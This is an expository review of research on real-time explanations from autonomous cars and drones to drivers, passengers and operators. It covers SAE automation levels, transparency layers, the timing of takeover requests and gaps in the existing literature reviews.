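# Real-time explanations for autonomous vehicles and drones

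## What a real-time explanation is and how much time it has

A real-time explanation is a reason for a driving or flight decision that reaches people while the vehicle is still operating, and early enough for them to use it. The vehicle may be a self-driving car or a drone (an unmanned aerial vehicle, or UAV). Both increasingly rely on neural networks to interpret sensor data and choose a course, but the networks' outputs come without reasons that a driver or operator can follow. Research on this problem comes partly from explainable artificial intelligence, which studies how to make AI systems' outputs intelligible, and partly from human factors, which studies how people work with machines. Most of this research concerns cars, and *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), deliberately excludes drones to treat road vehicles in depth.

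Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, staged two scenes in a driving simulator. In one, a self-driving car in a forest slows down because it has detected a deer behind a tree on the right that might run out, but the person inside sees only an empty road. In the other, a car stops at a green light because data from a network show that an emergency vehicle may be about to cross.

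A car that slows for a deer could sound a chime. The chime is an alarm, which draws attention but leaves the person to find the cause. A dashboard that reads "Slowing down" is a status display, which confirms what the person can already feel. "Deer behind the tree on the right" is an explanation, because it connects the slowing to something in the world. The car could also store its detections and commands in a log for someone to read later. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate the use of such records with the "Molly problem", a case from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl who is crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. The vehicle's observations and the road rules it acted on give investigators clues after the collision, too late to help Molly.

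Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as any intelligible information, in text, speech or pictures, that gives a reason or part of a reason for an event. By this definition, a warning can also be an explanation. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) contrast two messages for a car about to brake by itself, "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead". The second message both warns the driver and gives the reason for the braking.

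Several terms describe when an explanation comes and how a system produces it:

- A proactive explanation comes unasked, in anticipation of a need. A reactive one comes on request after an event, as when a passenger asks why the car stopped.
- A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method computes after the decision. The term concerns how the explanation comes about, and a fast post-hoc method can still deliver it before the car reaches the deer. (Omeiza and colleagues also use the word for accounts that investigators read after a crash.)
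- Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. If the car braked for a shadow and the screen shows a deer, the message is prompt, clear and wrong.

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between explainability, which is a property of the AI model, an explanation, which is the information people receive, and an explainable interface, which arranges that information for a particular task. This distinction helps locate faults, because a good model can have a bad interface.

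### The people addressed

Omeiza and colleagues divide the audiences for explanations into end users, technical staff such as developers, and regulators, a group that includes insurers. Technical staff and regulators mostly work with explanations after the journey. People who might use an explanation during the journey differ in what action they can still take.

A driver can brake, steer, take over, or choose not to intervene. A passenger has almost no controls, but can hold on, ask a question, perhaps request a stop, and decide whether to ride in such a car again. Other road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, can wait, cross, or get out of the way, but they can't see a screen inside the vehicle and must rely on what it displays on the outside.

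SAE Update (2021) reports that the standards body SAE added remote assistance and remote driving to its vocabulary. A remote assistant advises a stuck vehicle, and a remote driver controls a vehicle from a distance. In both cases, the radio link adds delay, and the operator judges the scene from what the cameras send.

The drone operator has the same handicap and, not being aboard, also can't feel the aircraft turn. The operator may be able to hold the drone in place, reroute it, land it or abandon the mission. Kong and colleagues treat pilots and operators of advanced military systems as a separate audience because they want more technical detail than ordinary end users do.

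Many operators are humans on the loop, who supervise one or more autonomous vehicles without steering them and can intervene. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the supervisor is often the final authority, especially in military settings, and operators in this role are known to lose track of the situation or trust the machine too much or too little. An explanation for them has to support one decision, whether to intervene.

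### Automation levels and takeover requests

A person's role in a car depends on the automation level. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). Up to level 2, the human driver watches the road throughout. At level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, but a "fallback-ready user" must respond to its requests. At level 4, the system doesn't need that user within the conditions it was built for, though it may still alert people in the vehicle. At level 5, it drives everywhere without a person.

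An SAE level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, so the level can change several times during a journey. The levels describe the role that the design expects of a person, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. They exclude automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment, and hazard warnings because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. A car at level 0 can therefore still brake by itself, and its driver may then need an explanation. SAE wrote the scale for road vehicles, so it does not cover drones.

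A takeover request is a signal that a person should resume control or make a decision for the vehicle. SAE's *automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, uses the formal term "request to intervene" for a notice that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The definition used here is wider because it also covers a remote operator who must choose between two routes without steering. Adding a reason, such as "Take over: lane markings missing", turns the request from an alarm into an explanation.

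Regulators have still not settled who may receive such requests and what duties those people have. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* by calling for harmonised definitions of "driver" and "fallback user" and warning against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems.

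### Situation awareness and the three transparency layers

To take over well, a person needs situation awareness, which means understanding what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. In a 1995 account, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. In the forest, perception is noticing the deer and the slowing car, comprehension is seeing that the car is slowing because of the deer, and projection is foreseeing a collision if the deer runs.

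Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues instead asked what information a machine should supply so that an operator can understand it. They were writing at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with military robots in mind. Their SAT model has three levels, here called transparency layers.

| Layer | Information | Car in the forest | Drone on a delivery |
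|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or intends to do | "Slowing to 30 km/h." | "Diverting to the northern landing site." |
| 2 | Why | "Deer behind the tree on the right." | "Headwind is draining the battery." |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | "The deer may run onto the road." | "Landing in four minutes; reserve uncertain." |

Endsley's levels build on one another, since a person must notice a deer before predicting what it will do, but the transparency layers don't have to. Chen and colleagues suggest that to make a decision in a time-sensitive situation, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (layers 1 and 3), without the reasoning between them. However, an operator who lacks the reasoning cannot tell when it rests on a mistake. In an example from the 2018 revision of the model, a machine plans around three constraints, and the operator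 knows from other sources that one of them no longer matters. Only a message about the machine's reasoning would show the operator that the plan is worse than it needs to be.

Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as more layers give the operator more information to read, though a display can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator, such as a plan's chance of success. They also don't expect transparency in itself to raise trust, since someone who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the system's correct decisions and override its wrong ones.

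The model has since been extended from military robots to road vehicles. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies it to people who ride in or drive autonomous cars, but notes that different people and contexts need different communication. Papers that share the general idea don't always number the levels the same way. Chen and colleagues put plans in level 1, whereas *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses level 1 for the system's present state and level 3 for planned actions. A claim that "level 3 information helps" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

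### The time account

An explanation uses up time at five points. The vehicle has to detect the hazard, its software has to generate a message, and a loudspeaker or screen has to deliver it. Then the person has to comprehend the message and act. If the explanation is to help someone avert the hazard, all of this has to fit:

**detection + generation + delivery + comprehension + action ≤ time to the hazard**

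The clock on the right starts when the hazard first comes within range of the sensors. The machine has to detect the hazard, then generate and deliver the explanation. Engineers can shorten these steps with better sensors, faster software or fewer words. The person then has to understand the explanation and act, and design influences how long that takes only indirectly, through wording, training and the demands it makes on attention.

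In an invented example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (about 14 metres a second) is 83 metres from an obstacle, which it will reach in six seconds if it holds its speed. Detecting the obstacle and generating the explanation take half a second each, understanding the explanation takes one second, and acting on it takes two. That leaves two seconds to deliver it. At 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds to speak, leaving 1.2 seconds to spare. "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, which is 0.8 seconds too long.

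Two common measures cover parts of this sum. The time budget runs from the takeover request or warning until the hazard or the system's limit. In the example it is five seconds, because detection and generation took the first second. Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control input, so it includes comprehension but only the start of the action. A driver whose takeover time is shorter than the time budget may still hit the obstacle, because the car needs time to respond to the brakes.

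Treating the stages as separate is a simplification. In practice they can overlap, which makes the total time shorter than the sum of the stages. For example, a driver may brake at the word "obstacle" without waiting for the rest of the sentence, and a chime can sound while the software is still composing the reason. A vague message can lengthen the total time, because the driver has to search the scene for what it refers to. A supervisor of several drones must first work out which drone the message concerns.

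Meanwhile the vehicle keeps moving and updating its plan. A control cycle is one pass from sensor input to a new plan or command. At ten cycles a second, each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds and the vehicle completes sixty in six seconds, so a reason that was correct when the software began to write it may be out of date when the person hears it. The risk depends on how long the system takes to generate a message. Selecting a fixed phrase takes almost no time, but a vision-language-action model (a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs driving or flight actions, often with text) may need several cycles to write a sentence.

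The time available for an explanation also varies. A drone that can hover safely can sometimes postpone the deadline, but a car in motorway traffic seldom can. Kong and colleagues distinguish "soft protection", in which the machine warns and explains and the person may override it, from "hard protection", in which the machine itself intervenes. When hard protection works, the driver doesn't need to understand the hazard before the car brakes. The explanation can come after braking begins, and its purpose is then to keep a startled driver from reacting badly to the manoeuvre rather than to avert the hazard.

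### Passengers and drivers

Wiegand and colleagues point out that the people in their simulator did not need to take over, so they had no time limit for interpreting the explanation. Without a time limit, the display can show the detected objects, their predicted movements and the planned route, and it can appear after the car has reacted or only when someone asks. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) make the same distinction by automation level. Transparency is part of the handover when the vehicle must hand control to a driver, while at level 5 it serves mainly trust and comfort.

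Each of these choices can be wrong for a driver who must act. A detailed picture takes longer to absorb and draws the driver's eyes away from the road. An explanation after the event covers a decision that the driver can no longer change. For this reason, Koo and colleagues argue for "feedforward", information given before the event, over feedback. Waiting for a question works only if the driver knows there is something to ask. Even a short message can be too much to take in if it combines the car's action with its cause. Koo and colleagues imagine a driver who hears both at once and wonders which to think about first.

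"The car has seen the deer and is slowing" may reassure a passenger, but a driver could take it to mean that they don't need to do anything. Telling a passenger who has no pedal to "Brake now" would frighten them, though this mistake is less serious. At level 3, the passenger and the driver are often the same person, who may be watching a film one moment and responsible for the car a few seconds later. The interface has to change how it explains things at the takeover request, when that person has the least time to adjust.

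## What existing reviews have covered

Most reviews of explanations for self-driving vehicles cover either methods for extracting reasons from a neural network or studies of the people who receive those reasons. Separate reviews cover driver takeovers. To learn whether an explanation helps a driver in the last few seconds before a hazard, a reader has to combine all three kinds of review, which is awkward because their authors searched for different things.

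Among the reviews of methods, the 2021 survey by Omeiza and colleagues is broad. It categorises the audiences for explanations, goes through the operations of a self-driving car, and proposes a conceptual framework for explaining those operations. The review by Zablocki and colleagues (2022) covers only vision-based driving. According to the summary by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, it organises the post-hoc methods for black-box driving systems and then discusses systems designed to be interpretable from the start.

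*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) is a systematic review focused on safety. It treats explanations as a tool that helps developers find and debug malfunctions and helps users match their trust to what the car can do. The review ends with SafeX, a modular framework for delivering explanations to users while keeping the AI models safe. It describes this plan for combining methods as conceptual, so SafeX is not evidence that the combination works in a moving car.

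Reviews that focus on people include one by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, whose published version appeared in March 2025, and *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from the Queensland University of Technology. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, cites the systematic review as Zhu and colleagues (2025). *Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, by Capallera, Angelini and colleagues, reviews interfaces that keep a supervising driver aware of the surroundings in case they have to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* covers takeover time, time budgets and takeover outcomes.

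| Review | Vehicles | Dates and papers | Organising questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omeiza and colleagues | Road vehicles; drones excluded by choice | Published 2021 | Who needs an explanation, and of which driving operation? |
| Zablocki and colleagues | Vision-based self-driving cars | Published 2022 | Explain a black-box model afterwards, or design an interpretable one? |
| *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* | Self-driving cars | Published December 2024 | How can explainable AI make driving software safe and trustworthy? |
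| Tekkesinoglu and colleagues | Cars, including their signals to people outside | Searched 2018–2023; 135 papers | Why, what and how to explain? |
| *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* | Automated road vehicles | Searched 2000–April 2024; 59 articles | What, when and how to explain? |
| Capallera and colleagues | Automated cars | 37 articles | Which interfaces support the driver's situation awareness? |
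| *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* | Automated cars | Searched 2010–2025; 100 articles after screening | How long do takeovers take, and how do they turn out? |

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues also describe narrower reviews. Kettle and Lee covered augmented-reality displays, which draw information over the driver's view of the road. They found signs that the displays can improve trust and safety, but called for research on long-term effects and poor visibility. Xing and colleagues reviewed how people think and behave when they share control with a car or take over from it. Atakishiyev and colleagues proposed a framework that includes legal and social requirements.

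Tekkesinoglu and colleagues warn in their review that generating explanations must not slow the vehicle's other software, but they give no processing time for any method they cover and no time budgets for the takeover studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* is about time, but its search terms include neither "explanation" nor "transparency". The two reviews therefore can't simply supply the two halves of the time account from the previous section, because the driver's half would come from experiments with one set of hazards and messages, and the machine's half from methods that may never have produced a message for a driver.

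### Task, information and communication

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues divide their subject into the explanatory task (why to explain), explanatory information (what to explain) and the communication of that information (how to explain). They put two questions under each:

- **Task:** Which factors shape the need for an explanation? How do timing and the criticality of the situation affect it?
- **Information:** How is it structured across the transparency layers? How do the task and context change what each layer contains?
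- **Communication:** How does the information reach people inside the vehicle? How does it reach people outside?

The car that stops at a green light for an approaching emergency vehicle illustrates the scheme. The designer first defines the task, which depends on the person addressed, the driving operation and the function of the explanation. Here the person might be a passenger, the operation planning (the car has decided to wait) and the function to keep the passenger's trust at a sensible level. The designer then chooses the information. "Stopping" belongs to layer 1, the approaching emergency vehicle to layer 2, and the expected length of the wait to layer 3. Finally, the designer chooses a channel, such as a voice or a screen. If the person is instead a driver who might press the accelerator, the task is different and the designer has to choose the information and channel again.

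Tekkesinoglu and colleagues classify the people who receive explanations by splitting Omeiza and colleagues' category of end users into internal and external stakeholders. Drivers and passengers are internal. Pedestrians, cyclists and the drivers of other vehicles are external, and so are remote operators, who face no physical risk but are still legally responsible and under emotional stress.

The driving operations are perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception detects the road and the objects on it, and localisation works out where the vehicle is. Planning chooses a route or manoeuvre, and control carries it out through steering and speed.

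The functions of explanations vary with the automation level. At levels 1 to 3, explanations help drivers maintain situation awareness, return safely to manual driving, and calibrate their trust. At levels 4 and 5, they also serve people outside the car, who can't make eye contact with a driver. Explanations can also be used for commentary driving, in which the car talks through its driving as an instructor would, so that a learner picks up the reasoning. The reviewers suggest that the need for explanations may be greatest at intermediate levels, where a driver supervises the car but is less engaged in driving it.

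Under information, the review adopts the three transparency layers of Chen and colleagues. It also draws on an IEEE standard that separates documentation given before people use a system from explanations given during use. The review concentrates on explanations given during use, though earlier documentation, such as a briefing or training session, can affect how a driver understands a message months later.

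For people inside the car, the reviewers found research on all three layers, with layer 3 mainly in studies of takeovers. For people outside, they found work on layer 1, such as lights that show that the car is driving itself or about to stop, but none on reasons or predictions. Such explanations are difficult partly because everyone nearby can see a sign on the outside of a car, so a reason meant for one pedestrian may confuse a driver in the next lane.

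The communication part lists ways to convey information inside the vehicle (screens, head-up displays, light strips, vibration, speech and altered background music) and outside it (light bands, displays and projections onto the road). In most of the studies that involve interaction, information flows only from the car to the person. The reviewers call for more work on letting users ask for more detail or correct the car, for instance by telling it that a pedestrian isn't going to cross.

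### The grid of timing and criticality

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues answer their question about timing with a grid adapted from Schneider and colleagues. It separates proactive from reactive explanations on one axis and critical from non-critical situations on the other. Critical situations threaten health or life, while in non-critical ones the car does something harmless but questionable.

A warning that the lane markings are disappearing and the driver must take over is proactive and critical. The message "Yielding to pedestrians!", shown when the car has been stopped for longer than usual, is proactive and non-critical. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes on an empty road, the answer is reactive and non-critical. An explanation of a near miss or collision, given on request, is reactive and critical.

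The totals below count the papers that the review lists in each cell. "User-centric" papers focus on what people need and usually include tests with people, while "technical" papers focus on how the driving system works and usually assess explanations with numerical measures.

| | Critical situation | Non-critical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 54 papers (43 user-centric, 11 technical) | 31 papers (12 user-centric, 19 technical) |
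| Reactive | 10 papers (2 user-centric, 8 technical) | 40 papers (4 user-centric, 36 technical) |

The proactive critical cell is the largest, and it is the most important for a driver with seconds to act. Most of its papers are user-centric. Most of the technical papers are in other cells, with 36 of the 74 in the reactive non-critical cell. So researchers who study people in urgent situations and researchers who build methods for extracting reasons have largely worked on different problems. A designer who wants to combine a tested warning with a method for generating it will find few papers that cover both.

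Many of the technical papers in the reactive cells describe a computation and involve no one who could request an explanation. Seven papers in the review use saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, and six of them are in the reactive cells, although a car could compute such a map while it is still braking. The reviewers also cite three post-hoc methods as examples of answering a request, but their own grid lists two of the three under proactive explanations. The review does not clearly separate how software computes an explanation from when a person receives it, so its total of 50 reactive papers is a poor guide to how much researchers know about answering people's questions.

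Few papers cover reactive explanations for critical events. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues list ten, only two of them user-centric, and say that the literature hasn't explored these explanations sufficiently. They also leave open whether people need an explanation immediately after a critical situation. The answer matters during the journey as well as in court, because a driver who has just been through an emergency stop may have to decide within seconds whether to let the car continue.

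The reviewers are more confident about legal uses. They write that current techniques can already answer what happened, how and why, and so help to establish who was responsible. Ten papers are thin evidence for that claim. An explanation can also help to establish the cause of a crash only if it is faithful, and a plausible but wrong one could mislead an investigation.

### Gaps in the 135 papers

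Only 67 of the 135 papers specify whom the explanation is for. Of these, 32 address drivers, 8 address passengers, 7 address both, 16 address pedestrians and 4 address other vehicles. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues judge that the other 68 were mainly for technical users who want to understand a model's behaviour. The taxonomy also includes remote operators, but none of the 67 papers addresses them.

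The papers are spread just as unevenly across driving operations. The review lists 89 under control, 24 under perception, 16 under planning and 2 under localisation, with 5 more that cover several operations together. These add up to 136 because one paper appears under both perception and control. The reviewers identify planning and localisation as gaps, and all 18 papers in those two categories are technical.

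The shortage in planning is a serious problem for real-time explanation. When a passenger asks why the car is waiting or has chosen a certain lane, a full answer often has to come from the planner, which weighed that choice against others. The explanation "The car is braking because of a pedestrian" links an object to a control action but leaves out why the car didn't go round the pedestrian. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues note that much planning research relies on the car's actions to make its plans understandable, and that designers still have to translate updated plans into a form ordinary users can follow.

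They also conclude that the literature gives limited coverage to automation levels 1 to 3, but the gap in their own lists looks smaller than this wording suggests. The lists include 57 papers on levels 1 to 3 and 78 on levels 4 and 5. For proactive explanations in non-critical situations, there are more papers on the lower levels, 18 compared with 13. Among user-centric papers on proactive explanations in critical situations, the two groups are almost equal, at 21 and 22.

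A bigger difficulty is that the review groups levels 1 and 2, where drivers should already be watching the road, with level 3, where users may have to look up and find the hazard. The total of 57 papers therefore doesn't show how many concern level 3 users. The review assigns only 11 papers to the safe transition from automated to manual driving, 9 of them at levels 1 to 3.

The reviewers also found no paper in which a vehicle's explanations used its observations of people, such as signs that a driver is drowsy or a passenger is confused. They found that technical presentations seldom reach a vehicle's interface. Their catalogue lists seven papers with saliency maps, nine with graphs, plots or decision trees, and four with bird's-eye views, but records no interactive user evaluation for any of these formats.

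Tekkesinoglu and colleagues use these gaps to draw up a roadmap with four aims: to know who is being addressed, to generate explanations in time, to communicate them in a human-friendly way, and to keep learning from feedback. On timing, they propose that a car should explain itself when it departs from its usual behaviour, meets an unusual situation, acts on information that the user can't see, or breaks a rule or a stated preference. The proposals seem sensible, but the researchers derived them from the literature and did not test them. They also warn of side effects, including alert fatigue and drivers who rely on the explanations and stop paying attention.

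### The Queensland review on content, timing and channel

The Queensland reviewers followed the PRISMA guidelines for systematic reviews. They searched five databases, identified 266 articles and kept 59. A machine-generated summary of their conclusions on the website of JoVE, a scientific video publisher, gives the direction of each finding but not the effect sizes or the number of studies supporting it.

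*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* has the most firmly worded summary on what explanations should contain. It concludes that explanations that clarify the car's reasoning are more effective than those that describe its actions. In terms of the transparency layers, layer 2 is more effective than layer 1. The review concerns trust, acceptance and situation awareness, so "more effective" doesn't necessarily mean that drivers avoided more collisions.

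The review recommends explaining before the car acts but leaves the best moment to further research. Choosing that moment is the main difficulty for a real-time system, because "before" could mean half a second or ten seconds before braking. According to the review, combining channels works best when they are distinct, which apparently means that each carries different information. Otherwise, a visual explanation alone is preferable. Narrative perspective, such as "I am braking" or "The car is braking", also affects trust, but the summary doesn't specify which perspective increases it.

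Tekkesinoglu and colleagues also report that explanations given before an action promote more trust than those given afterwards. This agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be, because the Queensland search period includes all of theirs and both conclusions probably rest on some of the same experiments. *PsyLingXAV*, a short overview of user studies by Zadeh, Li and colleagues, reports that the effect of timing varies with the driver's age, and that giving no explanation may be enough at extreme levels of risk.

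The two reviews are harder to reconcile on how explanations should be delivered. The Queensland review falls back on visual explanations, but Tekkesinoglu and colleagues advise against relying on a display for urgent messages, because drivers who look back and forth between the road, the display and another activity can miss a change. They favour combining sound with visual cues for takeover requests, though they also cite a study in which the combination made drivers' decisions worse. Urgency may explain part of the disagreement, since a passenger with time to read can use a screen, while a driver looking at a phone needs a signal they will notice wherever they are looking. Neither review establishes how much spoken detail such a driver can use.

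Rakotonirainy and colleagues also report, from the Queensland review, that developers usually decided what the explanations would contain, with little involvement from users, and rarely tailored them to the driving context. This limits all of the recommendations above, because comparing two messages shows only which of the two worked better, and a third message that no developer thought of might have done better than both. The review also calls for real-world validation, which is another reason to treat its advice on content as a good starting point and its advice on timing and channel as provisional.

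### How the searches shaped the results

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues searched Google Scholar with two sets of words. One combined "explainable", "autonomous", "vehicles" and "driving", and the other combined "transparency", "feedback" and "communication" with words for autonomous cars. They found 169 papers and kept 135 after removing duplicates, papers with no element of explanation or transparency, and papers that offered only a conceptual framework.

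They call the result a "state-of-the-art" review, a more flexible format than a systematic review. It allowed them to include preprints and technical reports, and it didn't require a formal assessment of each study's quality. Outsiders also can't exactly reproduce how Google Scholar ranks its results, so another team using the same search terms might not have found the same 169 papers. The counts above describe this collection well but are only a rough guide to the field.

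*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* used a stricter search, limited to titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus and Web of Science. A paper had to mention a human or driver, interaction or cooperation, an automated vehicle, a takeover or transition of control, and a term for time or performance. The search found 185 records in Scopus and 92 in Web of Science. The review removed 74 duplicates and another 103 records that did not deal with people during takeovers or did not discuss takeover time, time budgets or performance, leaving 100.

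Suppose an abstract reads: "We played drivers of an automated car one of two spoken warnings before a takeover and measured their reaction time." The experiment is directly relevant to real-time explanation, but the takeover search would miss it because the abstract contains no form of "interact" or "cooperate". The other search might find it, since Google Scholar can also match words in the body of a paper, but it could appear far down the list because its abstract contains neither "explainable" nor "transparency". Research on warnings is older than the term "explainable AI", and its authors had no reason to use that vocabulary.

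The reviews' search dates also exclude some papers. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues searched from 2018, so they miss the 2014 experiment by Koo and colleagues on what a car should say when it brakes, though it falls within the Queensland search period. The closing dates have a larger effect. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues searched to the end of 2023 and the Queensland search ended in April 2024, so neither covers later research on language models that write explanations as the car drives. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues mention large language models only briefly, as a promising route to more personal interaction. By 2026, Rakotonirainy and colleagues were proposing that such models generate the system's explanations.

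The older results may not fully apply to explanations that a language model writes during the drive. In the earlier experiments, developers wrote the messages in advance, so the experimenters could make sure that the reason was correct and arrived on time. They can't be sure of either with generated text. Findings about which kind of message people prefer may still hold, but experiments with prepared messages can't show what happens when a message is late or false.

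### Drones

Drones get little coverage in these reviews, largely because of the reviews' scope. Omeiza and colleagues deliberately excluded them. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues used two sets of search terms, both containing "driving", which few drone papers would have reason to use. The takeover search accepts "vehicle", so it would match "unmanned aerial vehicle", but it would miss an abstract that used "drone" or "UAV" instead, unless the abstract also mentioned a car or driving.

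Research on people who supervise drones and military robots often uses other terms, such as "operator", "agent transparency" and "human-autonomy teaming", so a search for reviews of it has to include them. The counts for cars don't show how much work on drones exists. Some authors have covered both cars and drones. Kong and colleagues could do so because they organised their survey around the explainable interface.

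Much of the car review's taxonomy would suit a drone. A drone also perceives, localises itself, plans and controls its motion, and an explanation to its operator can be proactive or reactive, in a critical situation or a routine one. But the evidence would need a different emphasis. If a drone stops in mid-air because it has lost its satellite signal, its remote operator needs an explanation about localisation. The review lists only two papers on localisation and none that address remote operators. Among the papers that name an audience, the largest group, with 32 papers, addresses drivers, who can check what the vehicle tells them by looking through the windscreen.

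## Deciding whether and when to explain

A self-driving car makes many decisions a minute, and most of them need no explanation. Designers can pick out the ones that do with four questions, asked in this order:

1. Does the person need to act?
2. How long is left?
3. Can the person see the cause?
4. Has the vehicle done something unexpected?

If the person needs to act, the time left determines how much the vehicle can tell them first. A driver with three seconds needs a signal to brake, and the reason has to wait even if the driver can't see the cause. With thirty seconds, the vehicle can give the reason before making the request. If nobody needs to act, whether an explanation is worth the interruption depends on whether the person can see the cause and whether the vehicle's behavior would surprise them. A car that slows down behind a queue in plain view can do so without comment, but a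 car that slows down for a deer hidden in a forest should mention the deer.

The order matters in an emergency. A driver three seconds away from an obstacle behind a bend has no time to listen to a full explanation, even though the obstacle is hidden and surprising and so seems to call for one.

Whether a person can see the cause also depends on where they are looking. Someone watching a film will miss a broken-down lorry directly ahead. A camera pointed at the driver could detect that they are looking away, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes gaze direction as a strong predictor of a delayed response. But it rates the evidence for such monitoring as still emerging, and notes that bad lighting or a blocked view can interfere with the camera.

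### People who don't need to act

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) propose in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that surprise should be the main reason for an autonomous system to explain itself unasked. The idea came from watching their own software agents, which sometimes turned suddenly away from their destination. The researchers nearly always suspected a fault at first, then found that the agent had a good reason, such as a more urgent task.

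Gervasio and colleagues list seven triggers for a proactive explanation. The first four match the situations in which Tekkesinoglu and colleagues want a car to explain itself. The engine fire and the no-fly zone in this table are examples from the paper.

| Trigger | What the person expects | What the software can check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual action | The vehicle will do what it did before in similar situations | Logs of its earlier decisions | A drone abandons a rescue because its engine is on fire |
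| Unusual situation | Normal operation | How rarely these conditions occur | A car drives at walking pace because the road has flooded |
| Hidden cause | The vehicle has the same information as the person | Whether the decision relies on data that the person lacks | A car leaves the motorway because of a jam ten kilometres ahead |
| Broken rule or preference | The vehicle will follow its instructions | Whether the plan violates a stored rule or preference | A drone enters a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds |

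The other three triggers are a choice between equally good options, a change of plan and an indirect route. They are especially relevant to drones, because an observer often guesses a drone's goal from its direction of flight. If a drone turns away from a fire to fetch equipment from a depot, an observer may think it is no longer responding to the fire.

Gervasio and colleagues base these triggers on what any reasonable teammate would expect, so they don't need a detailed model of what each person is thinking. This makes the triggers easier to program, but they can miss some surprises. For example, if a car always brakes early for a certain bend, the check against its logs finds nothing unusual. A passenger on their first ride may still be startled, because they are comparing the car with human drivers. An explanation might help them, but it would be tedious for someone who has taken that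 road every day for a month.

The paper offers little evidence that these are the right triggers. In its study, four people viewed snapshots of drones fighting fires and rescuing groups in an invented scenario. They could always ask basic questions, and in one condition they also received pop-up explanations of certain decisions. All four found the pop-ups useful, and one singled out explanations of anything counterintuitive or of a big change. But a study of four people looking at still images can't establish how often a moving vehicle should interrupt someone.

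The alternative is to explain everything, which quickly produces too many messages. Suppose a car brakes, turns or changes lanes every twenty seconds during a half-hour drive, and describes each manoeuvre in a three-second sentence. The passenger hears 90 messages, or four and a half minutes of speech. Most of them state the obvious, so the passenger may well stop listening before an important one arrives. An urgent message may also have to wait for a routine one to finish, unless the software can interrupt the routine one.

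Aviation has had the same problem. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite a survey of professional pilots that recommended minimising unnecessary alerts and ranking the rest by priority. They add that operators often have no training in prioritising several signals, which can cause accidents. Gervasio and colleagues want explanations during a mission to be brief and to fit the situation, because the person is already busy with a demanding task.

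The best evidence on when passengers welcome an explanation concerns the kind of situation. According to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2020) found that people tend to agree that near-crashes and emergencies need an explanation, and feel less need for one in ordinary driving. Individual traits, such as an aggressive driving style, also affect how much people want explanations. This supports using triggers to decide when to explain, rather than giving a constant commentary.

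Passengers most want an explanation in an emergency, when the car often has no time to give one before it brakes. They can't do anything about the hazard, so little is lost if the car brakes first and says "A cyclist pulled out" once it is safe. For a planned manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, the car can explain in advance, and the reviews associate explanations before an action with more trust. How far in advance the car should explain is still an open question. *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Atakishiyev, 2024) lists consensus on the timing of explanations as a task for future research.

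### How long a takeover takes

When a person has to take over, the vehicle's designers need to know how long the response will take. Takeover time ends with the person's first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. These thresholds exclude small movements that only steady the car.

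*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeover cases from the literature, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The reviewers also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from another analysis, which covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Real cars and simulators can evidently give quite different results. The drivers may differ too, since people who test cars for manufacturers have good reason to watch the road.

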